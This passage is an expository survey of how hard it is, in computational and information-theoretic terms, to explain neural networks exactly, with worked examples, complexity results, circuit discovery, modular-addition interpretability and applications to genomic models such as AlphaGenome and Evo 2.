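The output is 1 if $h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 \geq 1$, and 0 otherwise. This means it is 1 if the third protein is present, if exactly one of the first two is, or both. For the input (1, 0, 1) the output is 1. Three variables have eight subsets, so one can find every sufficient reason by hand.

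| Variables kept at their actual values | Can the others make the output 0? | Sufficient reason? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with (0, 0, 0) | No |
| $x_1$ | Yes, with (1, 1, 0) | No |
| $x_2$ | Yes, with (0, 0, 0) | No |
| $x_3$ | No | Yes |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | No | Yes |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | No | Yes |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | No | Yes |
| All three | No | Yes |

The smallest sufficient reason is $x_3$ alone. The pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ is also sufficient, and it is irreducible because neither variable is sufficient alone. Starting with all three variables and dropping one at a time, as long as the rest remain sufficient, can lead to either answer. If $x_3$ is dropped first, the result is the pair.

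Changing one variable alone does not turn this output to 0, but changing $x_1$ and $x_3$ together does, and so does changing $x_2$ and $x_3$. These pairs are the smallest contrastive reasons. Each pair shares a variable with every sufficient reason in the table, because the output cannot change while all the variables in a sufficient reason keep their values.

The method behind the table tries every setting of the free variables for every subset. Each variable is kept, set to 0 or set to 1, so $n$ variables require $3^n$ checks. Three variables require 27 checks, and twenty require about 3.5 billion, which would take about an hour at a million per second. Forty variables would take 385,000 years at that speed. A million variables have $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ subsets, a 301,030-digit number that also makes it infeasible to compute Shapley values directly from their formula. A better method could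 skip most of the checks, and complexity theorists study whether any method could skip enough of them for every possible network.

### How computer scientists grade difficulty

A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For a problem with $n$ variables, doubling $n$ makes a method with $n^2$ steps four times slower. A method with $3^n$ steps does not run in polynomial time, because each extra variable makes it three times slower.

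The class *NP* contains yes-or-no questions for which anyone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". An example is whether some selection from a list of long numbers adds up to exactly a given total. Finding the selection may take a very long time, but adding it up is easy. This problem is also *NP-complete*, which means a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. For questions in *coNP*, anyone can quickly check the evidence for a "no".

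Problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written $\Sigma_2^p$, have one search inside another. Solving one is like deciding whether a player has an opening move to which every reply loses. Even a machine that could instantly judge all the replies to one move would still have to search through the opening moves. Finally, *#P* contains problems of counting solutions.

### One layer, a decision tree and a deep network

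*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses these classes to compare three kinds of model whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. The first is the perceptron, a network with a single layer. The second is the decision tree, which tests one variable at a time and branches on the result until it reaches an output. The third is a network with several layers of $\max(0, \cdot)$ units and a final threshold.

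| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ variables? | Polynomial | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Is there a contrastive reason with at most $k$ variables? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| How many inputs give 1 when some variables are fixed? | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

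The perceptron is easy to explain because each variable adds to the total separately. Suppose the output is 1 when $4x_1 - 3x_2 + 2x_3 \geq 2$, and the input is (1, 0, 1), which gives a total of 6. Changing $x_1$ would lower the total by 4, changing $x_2$ by 3 and changing $x_3$ by 2. If only $x_1$ stays fixed, changing the other two can lower the total to 1, which is below the threshold. Fixing a different single variable would allow the total to fall even further, because $x_1$ can lower it the most. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both stay fixed, the total can't fall below 4, so these two form a smallest sufficient reason. The general method ranks the variables by how much they could lower the total, then fixes them in that order until the total can't fall below the threshold. A computer can do this for a million variables in about the time it takes to sort a million numbers.

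Researchers often describe decision trees as easy to interpret, and one can check a proposed reason for a tree's output quickly by following every branch that agrees with the fixed values and looking for a different output at the end. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder, because variables can matter in some branches and not in others, so no single ranking of them works. Barceló and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete even for decision trees.

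For a multilayer network, even checking one proposed reason is hard, because such a network can compute any logical formula. The unit $\max(0, 1 - x)$ computes "not", and $\max(0, x_1 + \dots + x_n - (n-1))$ computes "and". Suppose a network built from these units computes a formula and outputs 0 for a particular input. The empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when no input makes the formula true. Deciding whether any input makes a formula true is the Boolean satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so a fast method for checking sufficient reasons would also solve that problem quickly.

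Finding the smallest reason requires running this check inside another search. The outer search is for a set of variables whose values fix the network's output, and the inner search tests each candidate set by looking for values of the other variables that change the output. A million variables have about $2.8 \times 10^{53}$ sets of ten, and each set leaves 999,990 other variables to vary. The $\Sigma_2^p$ result means that the outer search would still be NP-hard even if every inner search could be solved in one step.

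Shallower networks are also hard to explain exactly, since the proofs of hardness need only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues do find that depth matters on a finer scale of difficulty. If an unproved assumption about that scale holds and the precision of the weights is limited, finding a smallest contrastive reason is strictly easier for networks of six layers than for networks of 36.

### Reasons that hold most of the time

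A strict sufficient reason is a set of variables that keeps the output the same for every possible setting of the other variables, including very rare ones, so it may have to be large. Accepting a set that keeps the output the same with a probability of, say, 95% makes the explanation more useful but can make it harder to find.

Fixing more variables can lower the probability that the output stays the same, as the three-protein network shows. For the input (0, 0, 1), its output is 1. If all combinations of the free variables are equally likely, then with nothing fixed the output is 1 for six of the eight inputs, or 75% of the time. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ fixed at 0, the output depends entirely on $x_3$ and is 1 only half the time. A search that drops variables one at a time can therefore stop too early, at a set that stops working if any one variable is dropped but that contains a much smaller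 set that works.

Finding an irreducible reason of this probabilistic kind is NP-hard even for a decision tree, according to a 2022 proof by Arenas and colleagues cited in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026). Without probabilities, the same task takes polynomial time. *Unifying Formal Explanations* then shows that the problem becomes easier when the explanation covers the network's general behaviour. One takes a random input, keeps its values for the variables in a set $S$, redraws the others, and records how often the output stays the same, averaged over all inputs. This average never falls as $S$ grows. In the three-protein network, it is 5/8 with nothing fixed and 3/4 with $x_1$ and $x_2$ fixed.

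Dropping variables one at a time therefore works for this average. When the inputs come from a fixed dataset, it takes polynomial time for any model, including deep networks. For a single prediction, Bassan and colleagues prove that finding an irreducible set remains NP-hard for deep networks. They also prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest set's size, unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time.

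The positive result is less helpful for DNA than it sounds. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 sequences whose letters vary independently and are equally common. Ten positions can hold $4^{10}$ combinations of letters, about a million, so around 99% of the sequences match no other sequence in the dataset at all ten positions. For these sequences, keeping those ten letters and redrawing the others from the dataset returns the same sequence, and so the same output. Almost any ten positions would count as a 99% sufficient reason, even ten that the network ignores.

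### Restricting the search to realistic inputs

A strict reason can include more values than it needs in practice, because it has to hold even for inputs that never occur. For the input (1, 0, 1), the value of $x_1$ alone was not a sufficient reason, because the output is 0 for (1, 1, 0). If the first two proteins never bind together in a real cell, (1, 1, 0) never occurs and the value of $x_1$ is enough.

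In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) formalise the restriction to realistic inputs by adding a second model, a detector that classifies each input as realistic or not. A sufficient reason then has to hold only for inputs that the detector accepts. Detecting realistic inputs is often harder than the original prediction, so the detector may have to be a deep network even when the model being explained is simple. Amir and colleagues prove that the detector then determines how hard it is to find an explanation. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron takes polynomial time without a detector, but is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete when the detector is a multilayer network. For a decision tree, finding the smallest contrastive reason goes from taking polynomial time to being NP-complete.

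Finding a smallest contrastive reason is NP-complete even when the model and the detector are each a single perceptron, although it is easy for either perceptron alone. The proof uses a version of the problem of choosing numbers that add up to a given total. One perceptron's threshold keeps the sum from being too high and the other's keeps it from being too low, so a change is acceptable only if it reaches the total exactly.

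If the original model is already a multilayer network, adding a detector of the same kind doesn't move the problem into a higher complexity class, but it does add a second network to analyze. For DNA, Evo 2's probabilities could serve as a detector, but the larger Evo 2 model has nearly 90 times as many parameters as AlphaGenome.

### Exact Shapley values

Computing exact Shapley values is also at least as hard as counting the inputs for which a network outputs 1, if the baseline is the average output over all $2^n$ inputs of 0s and 1s. Barceló and colleagues showed that this counting problem is #P-complete for multilayer networks. With this baseline, the scores add up to the actual output minus the average output, so anyone who has them can recover the average and multiply it by $2^n$ to get the count. In the three-protein network with the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 1 and the scores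 are 1/24, 1/24 and 1/6. They add up to 1/4, so the average output is 3/4 and six of the eight inputs give 1.

Computing exact Shapley values is #P-complete even for perceptrons, if the values explain the output after the threshold. Before the threshold, a perceptron is a weighted sum, and its Shapley values are trivial to compute. Barceló and colleagues show that when a perceptron's weights are small whole numbers, it is easy to count how many ways of filling in missing inputs give a particular output. They also show that a fast method can approximate this count to within any chosen percentage error. Under standard assumptions, neither result holds for multilayer networks.

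Amir and colleagues cite work by Arenas and colleagues and by Van den Broeck and colleagues showing that exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees. They also report that, according to Van den Broeck and colleagues, the difficulty of computing Shapley values depends on whether the variables are fully independent or linked through a naive Bayes model.

Programs such as SHAP avoid this barrier by sampling. Ten thousand random inputs usually give the average output of a yes-or-no network to within one percentage point, however many variables the network has. This is accurate enough for many purposes, but it can't guarantee an exact explanation, because if only one input in a billion changes the output, ten thousand random ones will almost certainly miss it.

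### Finding a circuit

The same difficulties arise when researchers look inside the network. A *circuit* is a part of a network that by itself carries out an identified piece of the network's behaviour. Researchers commonly search for circuits by ablation, which means switching off units and checking whether the behaviour remains. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many versions of this search in multilayer networks.

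In one basic version of the problem, a researcher asks whether some circuit of at most $u$ units gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. Checking a proposed circuit takes one run, but there may be an enormous number of circuits to try, and Adolfi and colleagues find that many versions of this problem are NP-hard, even for shallow networks. For many of the hard problems, they also rule out fast methods that come within a fixed distance of the best answer, or within any chosen percentage of it, or that are right with high probability. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking one candidate means searching through the inputs.

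A *quasi-minimal* circuit is easier to find. It produces the behaviour but fails if one particular unit is switched off. To find one, a researcher puts the network's units in order and switches off the first half. If the behaviour survives, the researcher switches off more units in the next test, and otherwise fewer. For a million units, this takes about 20 tests. The circuit may still contain many units that do nothing useful.

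In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components to illustrate how much these guarantees differ. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of components are 1. Component $v_1$ copies $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ copy $x_1$. Components $v_4$ and $v_5$ are both 1 when exactly one input is 1, and $v_6$ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$.

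| Circuit that gives the right output on every input | What its guarantee amounts to |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ to $v_5$ | Removing at least one of its components breaks it |
| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Removing any one component breaks it, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not |
| $v_2, v_4$ | No smaller part of it works |
| $v_1$ | No smaller circuit exists anywhere in the network |

The last two circuits have no component in common, yet each reproduces the whole network perfectly. Even a proof that a circuit works on every input doesn't show that it is the only correct account of how the network gets its answer.

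### What the hardness results leave open

These theorems concern the worst case. Assuming the usual beliefs about complexity classes, they show that no method is fast for every network, but a particular trained network could still be easy to explain. The hard examples are networks built to encode a difficult formula, and training on genomes may never produce anything similar. The difficulty of choosing positive whole numbers from a set to reach a given total also depends on the case. The problem is NP-complete when the numbers can be any length, but if the total is only 1,000, a computer can solve it quickly by keeping a list of the totals it can reach.

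Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for analyses that identify what makes a model hard to explain in practice. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis, arguing that nobody yet knows which simplifying assumptions real networks satisfy. They also point to experiments where the usual methods found circuits that disagreed with one another or failed to match the network, and suggest that real problems are at least as hard as the theory implies. Those failures show that existing methods are unreliable, but they are weak evidence that no better method exists, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem.

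Bassan and colleagues' hardness results also apply to the biological networks. They cover any architecture that can express at least what a plain multilayer network can, and transformers normally include layers of that kind. But hardness for a whole class of architectures doesn't establish how hard it is to explain AlphaGenome exactly with its present parameters, and nobody has measured that.

The theorems also concern exact or smallest answers, which people may not be able to use. Suppose a perceptron outputs 1 when at least half of a million variables are 1. If all of them are 1, a computer can find a smallest sufficient reason almost immediately, but that reason contains 500,000 variables. An exact explanation can therefore be quick to find and still be too long to use. A strict reason that works for every prediction can be even longer. Bassan and colleagues note that it has to include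 every variable that ever makes a difference, which may be nearly all of them.

### Guarantees for small networks

Hadad and colleagues show how far exact methods can currently go. They use a verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about a network's output for a continuous range of inputs. To check a circuit, they run a copy of it alongside the full network on the same input and use the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. Their method removes components one at a time and keeps each removal only if the proof succeeds.

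They compared this with a standard search that tests circuits only on sample images. The table gives average times and circuit sizes, and the share of the standard search's circuits that stayed within the tolerance for all small changes to those images. All the proved circuits stayed within it by construction.

| Task | Components | Standard search | Circuits that held | Search with proofs | Circuit size, standard / proved |
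|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 180 s | 5.8 / 6.8 |
| Recognising digits | 31 | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 612 s | 12.6 / 15.8 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 991 s | 28.9 / 29.6 |
| Recognising everyday objects | 72 | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 16.5 / 19.2 |

Most circuits from the standard search failed, although they were nearly as large as the proved ones. This is good evidence that testing a circuit on a few samples isn't enough. The proofs took 2,000 to 18,000 times as long, and they don't show what the circuits compute. Some circuits are also hardly a simplification. The one for traffic signs, for example, keeps about 30 of the 48 components.

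The digit network also provides some evidence that worst-case results can be too pessimistic. Hadad and colleagues looked for sets of up to three neurons that break the full network's behaviour when altered. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one neuron from each such set, just as every sufficient reason shares a variable with every contrastive one. The size of the smallest selection of neurons that includes one from each set is therefore a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. Finding that selection is NP-complete in general, but existing solvers found it for this network. In some runs, the circuit from the one-at-a-time search matched the limit exactly, so it was as small as possible. A 31-neuron network has only 4,991 sets of up to three neurons, but a network with a million neurons would have about 167 quadrillion.

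These networks are tiny compared with those trained on large biological datasets. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and the traffic-sign network has about 273,000, judging by its layer sizes. AlphaGenome has about 1,600 times as many parameters as the traffic-sign network, the largest Geneformer about 1,200 times as many, and the larger Evo 2 about 147,000 times as many. AlphaGenome also has 768 filters (sets of weights that slide across the input) in its first layer alone, while the everyday-objects network has 72 in total.

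Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models, though they expect the methods to keep improving. Another option is to use a simpler kind of network. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), for example, covers networks that add up a separate function of each input variable.

The DNA counterpart of a small change to an image would be a change to a few letters. A verifier that could handle AlphaGenome might prove that no change to three letters moves a prediction past a given limit, without testing every such change separately. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments, however, the verifier sometimes ran out of time even on the network with eight components.

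## Can an exact explanation be shorter than the network?

An exact explanation can be too long to use even when a computer finds it almost immediately, as with the 500,000-variable sufficient reason in the previous section. Unlimited computing time would not solve this problem. Researchers have studied how short an exact explanation could be using algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures things by the length of their shortest description.

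### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million sevens in a row have a very low complexity, because the 18-character Python program `print("7"*1000000)` prints them all. A million digits drawn at random almost certainly have no pattern to exploit, so a program that prints them has to contain them in some form. Each digit carries about 3.3 bits, so the program takes up about 415,000 bytes. The first million digits of pi look just as random, but a few lines of code can calculate them, so failing to find a pattern doesn't show that there is none.

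The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, such as the one a network computes, is the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for another.

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, but compression gives an upper limit, because a compressed file together with the software that unpacks it is itself a program that produces the original (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024, *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*). A better compressor lowers the limit, but there is no general way to tell whether a file could be made smaller.

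### An explanation that never errs

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to set a limit on explanation. He treats a network as a function $f$ and an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that approximates it, and writes $K$ for Kolmogorov complexity. If $g$ gives the same output as $f$ for every input, they are the same function, so any program for one is also a program for the other and $K(g) = K(f)$. It follows that

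$K(g) < K(f) \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$

Any explanation simpler than the network must therefore be wrong somewhere. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, but it doesn't show that $K(f)$ is large for any real network. $K(f)$ may be far below the number of parameters. For example, the two-input network at the start has nine parameters, but its output depends only on the sum of its inputs.

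The theorem also doesn't show that the error matters. It guarantees only one wrong output, and AlphaGenome accepts $4^{1{,}048{,}576}$ different sequences. Rao adds that the worst error is at least the smallest possible difference between two outputs. That means a wrong answer if the network answers yes or no, but if it predicts an amount of RNA, the difference could be in the last decimal place that the computer stores.

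Rao claims that a simpler explanation must also have an average error above zero, but this part of the proof seems to fail. A network could follow one simple rule for every DNA sequence that occurs in nature and give outputs as irregular as coin tosses for a million sequences that never occur. A program for the whole network needs about a million bits for the irregular outputs, while a program for the simple rule is far shorter and has an average error of exactly zero over natural sequences.

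Rao's proof covers inputs that never occur, but its argument about them does not work. Rao replaces the network's outputs for those inputs with something simple, then argues that the result contradicts the network's complexity, because the network could be described as this simpler function plus a list of corrections. The list counts toward the length of the description and may be very long, so there is no contradiction. The claim holds for the worst-case error, or for the average error when every possible input has some chance of occurring, but almost none of the sequences that AlphaGenome accepts occur in any organism.

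Another theorem concerns functions with no pattern. Rao considers a random yes-or-no function of $n$ yes-or-no variables, which is a table of $2^n$ random bits. Rao claims that nearly any program shorter than the table gets at least a quarter of the outputs wrong, but the calculation supports this only for programs shorter than about 18% of the table. With 20 variables, for example, the table has 1,048,576 bits, and a program that stores 60% of them and answers "no" for the rest is right about 80% of the time. In any case, a trained network that predicts well on new data can't be learning a random function, because the examples it has seen would carry no information about the others.

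### Does the length grow exponentially with the number of variables?

Rao also argues that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of input variables. He considers functions whose output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. One can approximate such a function to within an error $\delta$ by dividing the input space into a grid of boxes and recording the output at the centre of each. If there are $d$ variables, each between 0 and 1, a grid with $L\sqrt{d}/(2\delta)$ boxes along each side is fine enough. The table shows the results for $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

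| Input variables | Boxes along each side | Outputs to write down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 9 | 729 |
| 10 | 16 | 1.1 trillion |
| 100 | 50 | about $10^{170}$ |

This proves that a list of that length is enough, but a much shorter description may exist. For example, a function that returns the first of a million variables changes just as gradually, and one line of code computes it.

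Rao's second theorem only requires the length of an explanation to grow in proportion to the number of variables $d$ for a given error, although Rao presents it as proof that the exponential growth is unavoidable. It states that an explanation of $k$ bits has an error of at least $L/2^{k/d}$, up to a constant factor. For a million variables and an error of a tenth of $L$, that is about 3.3 million bits, the same as a million random decimal digits. The theorem also can't hold for every function in the class, because the class includes constant functions, which a tiny program reproduces exactly.

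Most functions with a given limit on how fast they change need descriptions whose length grows exponentially with the number of variables, but this doesn't show that any particular function does. With ten variables, dividing the range of each into four makes 1,048,576 boxes. Each box can hold either a small bump or a small dip, and every pattern of bumps and dips is a different function within the same limit. There are too few programs shorter than about a million bits to cover all the patterns, so most of these functions need a description about that long. With 20 variables, most would need about a trillion bits.

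This argument doesn't apply to a single trained network. The network's parameters and the rules for its layers already describe it exactly, and the length of that description doesn't depend on how complicated other functions of a million variables might be.

### The longest an exact description needs to be

The larger Evo 2 network has 40 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 640 billion bits, or 80 gigabytes. A plain-text book is about a megabyte, so the parameters take up as much space as 80,000 books, which would take about 219 years to read at one a day.

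| Network | Parameters | Size at 16 bits each | Equivalent in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer, larger version | 316 million | 632 megabytes | 632 |
| AlphaGenome | 450 million | 900 megabytes | 900 |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 7 billion | 14 gigabytes | 14,000 |
| Evo 2, larger version | 40 billion | 80 gigabytes | 80,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true complexity could be much lower. The parameters contain some noise from their random starting values and from the randomness of training. Ordinary compression can't remove this noise, because random numbers don't compress. DeMoss and colleagues therefore first look for simplified parameters that keep the network's error on its training data within a chosen tolerance, then compress those. The resulting files are 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods.

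They used this to follow networks learning arithmetic tasks such as modular multiplication. A network's estimated complexity rose while it was memorising its training examples and fell when it began to answer new ones correctly. In networks trained without a penalty on complexity, the estimate stayed high and the networks never learned to answer new examples. A falling file size can therefore show that a network has found a general rule before anyone knows what the rule is.

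Compressing the larger Evo 2 by a factor of 30 to 40 would still leave the equivalent of 2,000 to 2,700 books. The actual factor could be quite different, because genomes may not follow short rules the way arithmetic does. The compressed network would also only approximate the original, and a person could not read the file as an explanation.

### A short recipe and a long result

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that trained networks have short descriptions. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that researchers understand the code well but hardly understand the trained network, because most of the information in its weights comes from a complicated world. For example, no general principle would let someone work out that balloons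 are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns often hold them.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the difference with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go that well. They think Go would take a great many rules, and that any small set would leave out a lot of useful information. They also report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people still could not understand the compressed versions.

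Physicists can describe a gas with a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, without tracking every atom. Lillicrap and Kording argue that this works because the atoms are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique. The units of a trained network also have different weights and do different things, so a few quantities may not be enough to describe the network either.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument is still a conjecture. Failing to find a short description of Go is weak evidence that none exists, just as failing to see a pattern in the digits of pi would be. They acknowledge that someone may yet find a compact language for describing trained networks, and suggest that researchers could also look for a proof that this is impossible.

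The training recipe is also short only if it leaves out the data. The larger Evo 2 trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. At two bits per letter, these take up 2.3 terabytes before compression, or 29 times as much as the network's parameters. An exact description of how to train the network would have to include this data, so listing the parameters would probably be shorter.

### A network with a short procedure

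Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, going back to 0 after 112. Its layer sizes suggest that it has about 227,000 parameters. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network saw 30% of them in training. It quickly memorised these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

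Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network does this. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and does so for five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the two numbers are at the angles $\theta$ and $\varphi$, their sum belongs at $\theta + \varphi$, and the network works out this position with identities such as

$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$

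Finally, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is approximately a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five values of $k$, and it outputs the answer with the highest score. For the correct answer, every cosine is 1, the highest possible value.

The network needs several values of $k$ because a single value barely distinguishes the correct answer from some wrong ones. With $k = 14$, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because $14 \times 8 = 112$ is almost a full turn of the circle. If all five cosines are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores 1.4.

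This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested it by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing all the others reduced its error by 70%. They then replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with simple formulas, each using one frequency. The error rose by only 3%, and the accuracy stayed the same.

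A formula of a few lines describes a procedure that the network carries out with 227,000 parameters. Rao's theorem still applies, since the formula is simpler than the network's exact scores and differs from them. But the difference is not a problem here, because the formula is more accurate than the network.

The network's answers alone can be described even more briefly, as adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is above 112. Under Rao's definition, this is a complete explanation of the answers, although it leaves out the circles and cosines. The training script is another short description, since running it with the same random seed on the same hardware should reproduce every parameter. Kolmogorov complexity measures only a description's length, so both descriptions count even though neither gives the procedure the network learned.

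### Filling in the account

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that Nanda and colleagues' 2023 work described the middle layer's inputs and outputs but not how the layer turns one into the other. They studied a similar network that adds numbers from 0 to 58. Each unit in its middle layer contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral whose value has the required cosine form.

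Yip and colleagues used this to prove a limit on the layer's error without running the layer on every pair of numbers. For the network's four frequencies, the proven limits ranged from 48% to 70%, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the rectangles' errors cancel. They trained 150 more networks, and in 100 of the 151, every unit used the same main frequency for its input and output, as their account requires.

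Earlier work found that networks trained on modular addition learn two procedures, called the "clock" and the "pizza". McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these apparently different solutions are all versions of one abstract algorithm, including in networks with several layers. The algorithm is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method of identifying a number from its remainders. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar trigonometric steps in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

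This progress depends on a task with an unusually neat mathematical structure. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the work to related algebraic operations and notes that the Fourier methods, which break a pattern into waves, are specific to modular addition. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger networks would need automated methods.

### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

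Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead counts the operations a computer needs to prove that a network is accurate. Someone who knows nothing about the network has to run it on every input, while someone who understands it can skip most of the cases.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has 8,320 parameters, judging by its layer sizes, and there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks give each number a weight that is multiplied by about 3.4 for every increase of 1, so the largest number dominates, and then copy that number to the output.

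| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's separate paths, and inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the fact that much smaller numbers get little weight | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplified versions of two of the paths | 2 million | 28.3% |

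The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It works because, if these networks are right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, they are also right on the inputs that mix those numbers. The shorter proofs lose much more because their simplified picture of the network leaves out small irregular parts, and the guarantee must hold even if those parts combine in the worst possible way. In one case, this worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

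Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small. If they are right, a researcher could understand a network's main procedure and still be unable to prove much about its accuracy without a great deal of computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general test of explanations, since a good explanation should allow a short proof of a tight guarantee.

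Networks with far fewer parameters can still be hard to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, all trained on algorithmic tasks. The centre says the largest one it more or less fully understands has only 32 parameters. It lists work on modular addition among earlier attempts at full understanding, but says the field is not close to explaining the new networks to the standard it has in mind. The number of parameters is a poor guide to the length of an explanation, which also depends on how regular the task is and what standard the explanation has to meet.

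### What biology adds

In modular addition, one rule covers all 12,769 cases. Biology has general rules too, but it also has many facts that nobody can derive from a rule. The genetic code assigns each of 64 three-letter words to an amino acid or a stop signal. The code has some regularities, but no simple formula produces it, so a description has to list most of the entries. That list is short, but a network that predicts gene activity may need thousands of similar facts, such as which protein binds which motif and which enhancer controls which gene. Many of these facts are accidents of evolution, and knowing one may not help predict another. If a network has learned many unrelated facts, its shortest exact description has to be long enough to contain them all.

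A network's size limits how many separate facts it can hold. Storing a separate 16-bit number for each of the 3.1 million pairs of known motifs, in each of AlphaGenome's 5,930 human tracks, would take 37 gigabytes, about 41 times the size of the network. If the network represents all these combinations, it must use rules that many of them share. Evo 2 can't have stored all its training data, because the larger version has about 0.07 bits of parameters for each letter it trained on, and recording an arbitrary letter takes two bits.

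These limits show that the networks must have compressed biology somewhat, but the compressed version could still be very long. If only 1% of AlphaGenome's 900 books could not be shortened, an exact account would fill nine books. For the larger Evo 2, it would fill 800. Nobody knows the true percentage for either network. The frequent motifs might fit into the first few chapters, and rare exceptions might fill most of the remaining pages, as Lillicrap and Kording expect for the rules of Go.

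## How much of these networks' inner working has been identified?

Even if an exact account of Evo 2 would fill hundreds of books, researchers can try to identify parts of what it does. Studying units one by one worked for the modular-addition network, but in larger networks a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activity spread across a layer's units, and try to work out what each one represents.

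### Three features in two units

A layer can store more features than it has units, which researchers call *superposition*. Suppose a layer has two units, whose values can be negative, and the network needs three features: one for the start of a gene (A), one for the end of a gene (B) and one for viral DNA (C). It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

$A = (1,\; 0), \quad B = (-0.5,\; 0.87), \quad C = (-0.5,\; -0.87)$

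When a feature is active, the network adds the feature's direction to the values of the two units. To read the feature, a later layer multiplies each unit's value by the corresponding number in that direction, adds the two results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
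| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

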